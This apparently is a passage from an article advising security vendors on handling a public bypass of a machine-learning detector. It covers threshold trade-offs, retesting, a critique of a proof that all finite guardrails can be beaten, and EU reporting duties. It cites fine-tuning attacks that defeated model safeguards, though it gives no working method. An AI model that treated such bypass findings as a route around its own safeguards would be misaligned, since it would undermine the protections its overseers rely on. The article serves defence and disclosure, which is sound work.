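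Developers of language models have a similar reason not to rely on the model's training. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* cites Stanford research on fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains a model further to weaken its safeguards. These attacks bypassed Claude Haiku's safeguards in 72% of cases and GPT-4o's in 57%. Both models are now old, and the attack requires permission to train the model. Still, a limit on what an application can do would apply even after the model's safeguards had failed.

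### What a stricter threshold costs

A vendor can also lower the score at which the product blocks a file. This needs no new model, but it affects every customer. Suppose a product checks a million files a day, all but 100 of them harmless. If the change raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, the product wrongly flags about 3,000 files a day instead of 1,000. At five minutes each, reviewing the extra 2,000 takes about 167 hours, or a full day's work for about 21 people.

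The benefit of a stricter threshold depends on how many attackers use the bypass. If the threshold raises the number of malicious files caught from 70 to 90, it adds 100 false alarms for each extra file caught. That is worthwhile if a missed attack is more than 100 times as bad as a false alarm, which it may well be for a hospital. If hardly anyone uses the bypass and the change catches only two more files, it adds 1,000 false alarms for each one.

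The share of alarms that are real also falls, from about one in 15 (70 of 1,070) at the old threshold to about one in 34 (90 of 3,090) at the new one. Staff who keep finding nothing may start to dismiss alarms without looking, which would undo some of the benefit.

It is usually better to apply the stricter threshold only to files that show signs of tampering. If 20,000 of the million files do, the same rise of 0.2 percentage points adds 40 false alarms instead of 2,000. The real number would probably be higher, because legitimate files in that group already look suspicious, but even a rise ten times as large would add only 400. The stricter threshold would still catch the same attacks as long as the tampering check recognised them.

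### Testing the repair

A separate team should test the fix with new variations of the bypass, because the people who wrote the fix will tend to try the variations they already had in mind. The vendor should also invite the finder to test it. In 2019, the CERT Coordination Center advised security vendors to test their models with the public toolkits that researchers use to generate misleading inputs. These tests take little effort, but the toolkits contain known methods, so a good result shows only that the model resists those methods.

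If none of 300 independent variations gets through, the vendor can be about 95% confident that variations of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to an attacker who deliberately looks for a different kind.

Retesting a bypass once isn't enough, because the next model may be vulnerable to it again. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, told Help Net Security that model updates and changes to prompts or an agent's configuration should automatically trigger a set of test attacks. A vendor that added each reported bypass to such a set would notice if an old one began to work again.

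The set also needs new attacks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to test their products regularly once its main provisions apply in December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance, manufacturers will have to review whether new threats require new tests, not just repeat the same ones.

### What "fixed" can mean

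A vendor that calls a bypass "fixed" could mean that the published samples no longer work, that new variations rarely work, or that it has removed the cause of the model's mistake. Customers may take the word to mean that no bypass remains, which the vendor can't know. In 2019, CERT/CC warned that it expected attackers to find similar bypasses of Cylance's product after the patch.

A single working exploit proves that a program can be exploited, but no finite list of passed tests can prove that no exploit exists. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes this asymmetry in terms of mathematical logic. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small program with an exact specification has no exploit, but nobody has an exact specification of what makes a file malicious or a prompt harmful.

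NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, whose proof Resilient Cyber cites, concludes in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that can defeat it. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement.

Vassilev begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its policy then blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt makes a longer one that the policy also blocks. He treats guardrails as checkers that accept a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof they can verify.

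He then takes a blocked prompt x and a number n, and considers this statement:

"Every program that outputs x is more than n bits long."

There are finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement "no program of n bits or fewer outputs x" is true of infinitely many blocked prompts x. A program could search through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts this statement. It would need a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n, which is about 20 bits if n is a million. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits. If it ever output an x, the statement the checker had accepted would be false, because a program shorter than n bits would have output x. The checker can therefore never accept the statement for any x, although it is true of infinitely many.

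This limits what a checker can prove, but the unprovable statement is about how short a program can produce a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. The policy already blocks every x in the argument. Vassilev then concludes, with no further argument, that for every policy, some prompt evades it. As stated, this can't be true, because a rule to refuse all prompts is finite and no prompt evades it. The conclusion needs another assumption, perhaps that the system must still answer legitimate questions on the same subjects.

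Real models accept only a limited amount of text at once, so a finite list could in principle contain every harmful prompt. Vassilev replies that the limit is so large that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every possible string. He is surely right, but this is a practical obstacle, not a logical one. He also offers a second theorem for these systems, but in one of its two cases the statement about program length is false, so a checker that rejects it has made no mistake.

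His conclusion is still a sensible working assumption for any product that has to interpret ordinary language. The long record of successful jailbreaks and his discussion of ambiguity support it better than the theorem does. He gives the example of a request to explain how people break banks' encryption, which could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and a filter can't always distinguish them from the words alone.

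The proof doesn't show how much an attacker would have to spend, because it gives no method for finding a prompt that works. It applies equally to Grok 4.5 and to the models that FAR.AI judged far more expensive to attack. Vassilev acknowledges that new rules can make an attacker's task harder. NIST quotes him as saying that the goal is for "the cost of finding new exploits" to exceed attackers' resources. To get there, he recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating continuously, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

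By that standard, a vendor could report how much harder a repair has made the attack. If its testers needed two hours to find a working variation before the repair and three weeks afterwards, customers would learn more from those figures than from the word "fixed".

### Telling customers and dealing with the finder

The vendor should notify customers before the fix is ready, even if the first notice is short. That notice should include which products and versions the vendor has found to be affected, which it is still testing, what customers can change now, and whether the vendor has seen attacks. Later notices should explain how customers can check that they have the fix, since a computer that rarely connects to the internet may not receive it for weeks.

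If the finder has exaggerated, the vendor should correct the claim with figures. It might write: "We have confirmed the bypass. In our tests it got 65% of malicious files past the model and 35% past the whole product at default settings. We therefore don't agree that it works on almost any file." Customers can compare those numbers with the finder's. The 2019 post from BlackBerry Cylance gave no such figures. It did call machine learning the most effective approach to anti-malware, but that didn't help customers assess the bypass.

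The post also referred to "researchers" without naming Skylight. A vendor that resents the lack of notice can still credit the finder, because doing so doesn't endorse how they published. It can say separately that it would have preferred a private report. The NCSC toolkit advises vendors to thank finders promptly and tell them when the problem is fixed so they can retest it. It also recommends asking finders before naming them, since some prefer to stay anonymous.

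The toolkit was written for private reports, and some of its advice suits a public bypass less well. It says a vendor needn't commit to a timescale, and its sample policy allows five working days for a first reply. Once a bypass is public, customers have to decide whether to add another product or switch something off, and they need an estimated date for the fix to decide sensibly. If the date slips, the vendor can explain why.

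The toolkit also warns against forcing finders to sign non-disclosure agreements, and someone who has already published has little reason to sign one. Legal threats are worse, because attackers can still use what they have read, and the finder may stop helping just when the vendor needs samples and a retest. They can also fail, as CrowdStrike's attempt to stop NSS Labs from publishing did. If a finder still holds dangerous working material, a polite request to keep it private until a stated date is more likely to succeed.

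### When EU law requires a report

Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. Publishing a bypass doesn't by itself trigger this duty. The act's recitals, which help to interpret the binding text, exclude flaws found through good-faith testing. Skylight's tests on its own machines would therefore not have required Cylance to report anything, but a criminal's use of the same technique against a customer probably would have.

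It is harder to say how successful an attack must be before the vendor has to report it. The recitals describe active exploitation as a security breach that results from someone's use of a flaw. If an altered file gets past the model but another layer stops it, there is probably no breach to report. If the file infects a customer's computer, a cautious vendor should report it, at least when the attacker used a known bypass that works on many files. It is much less clear that the duty covers every piece of ordinary malware a product misses.

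The act also requires reports of severe incidents. According to the recitals, these are incidents that affect how the manufacturer develops, produces or maintains the product, such as an attacker planting code in its updates. On that reading, a bypass of the model would normally fall under the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities instead. Read literally, though, one of the act's definitions of a severe incident would include many antivirus failures, because it covers an incident that leads to malicious code running on a user's systems.

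The duty mainly concerns software that customers install. It covers an antivirus program, along with the manufacturer's own cloud scoring service if the program needs that service to perform one of its functions. Orrick reports that the act generally doesn't cover software that runs remotely and that users only access. That would exclude most chatbots that people use through a website, though a developer that also supplies an installed application should check whether the hosted model counts as part of that application.

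Another law firm guide, Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, says the duty also covers products sold before the act applied and products the manufacturer no longer supports. A vendor therefore can't leave an unsupported home edition out of its investigation.

The deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, which the official guidance takes to mean reasonable certainty after an initial assessment. That knowledge can come from a customer's complaint or a news report. For an invented antivirus vendor, the dates might fall like this:

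| Date | What happens | What the vendor owes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027 | A researcher publishes a bypass | No report yet |
| Wednesday 3 March, 10 a.m. | The vendor confirms that criminals used it to infect a customer | The first two deadlines start |
| Thursday 4 March, 10 a.m. | 24 hours have passed | Early warning |
| Friday 5 March | The vendor releases a stopgap | The 14-day deadline starts |
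| Saturday 6 March, 10 a.m. | 72 hours have passed | Fuller notification, including what users can do |
| Friday 19 March | 14 days have passed since the stopgap | Final report |

The final report is due 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available, so a stopgap can start the 14-day period long before the vendor has retrained its model. In that case, the vendor should say in the report that the underlying weakness remains. The vendor must also inform affected customers. If it doesn't tell them in time, the national computer security team that received the report may do so itself.

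Vendors file reports through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes each one to the relevant national team. A vendor that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

A vendor that isn't sure whether a bypass qualifies can report it voluntarily, and so can the finder. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the platform's website doesn't yet accept voluntary reports, so they would have to contact a national team or ENISA directly. Under the act, reporting doesn't by itself increase their legal liability.
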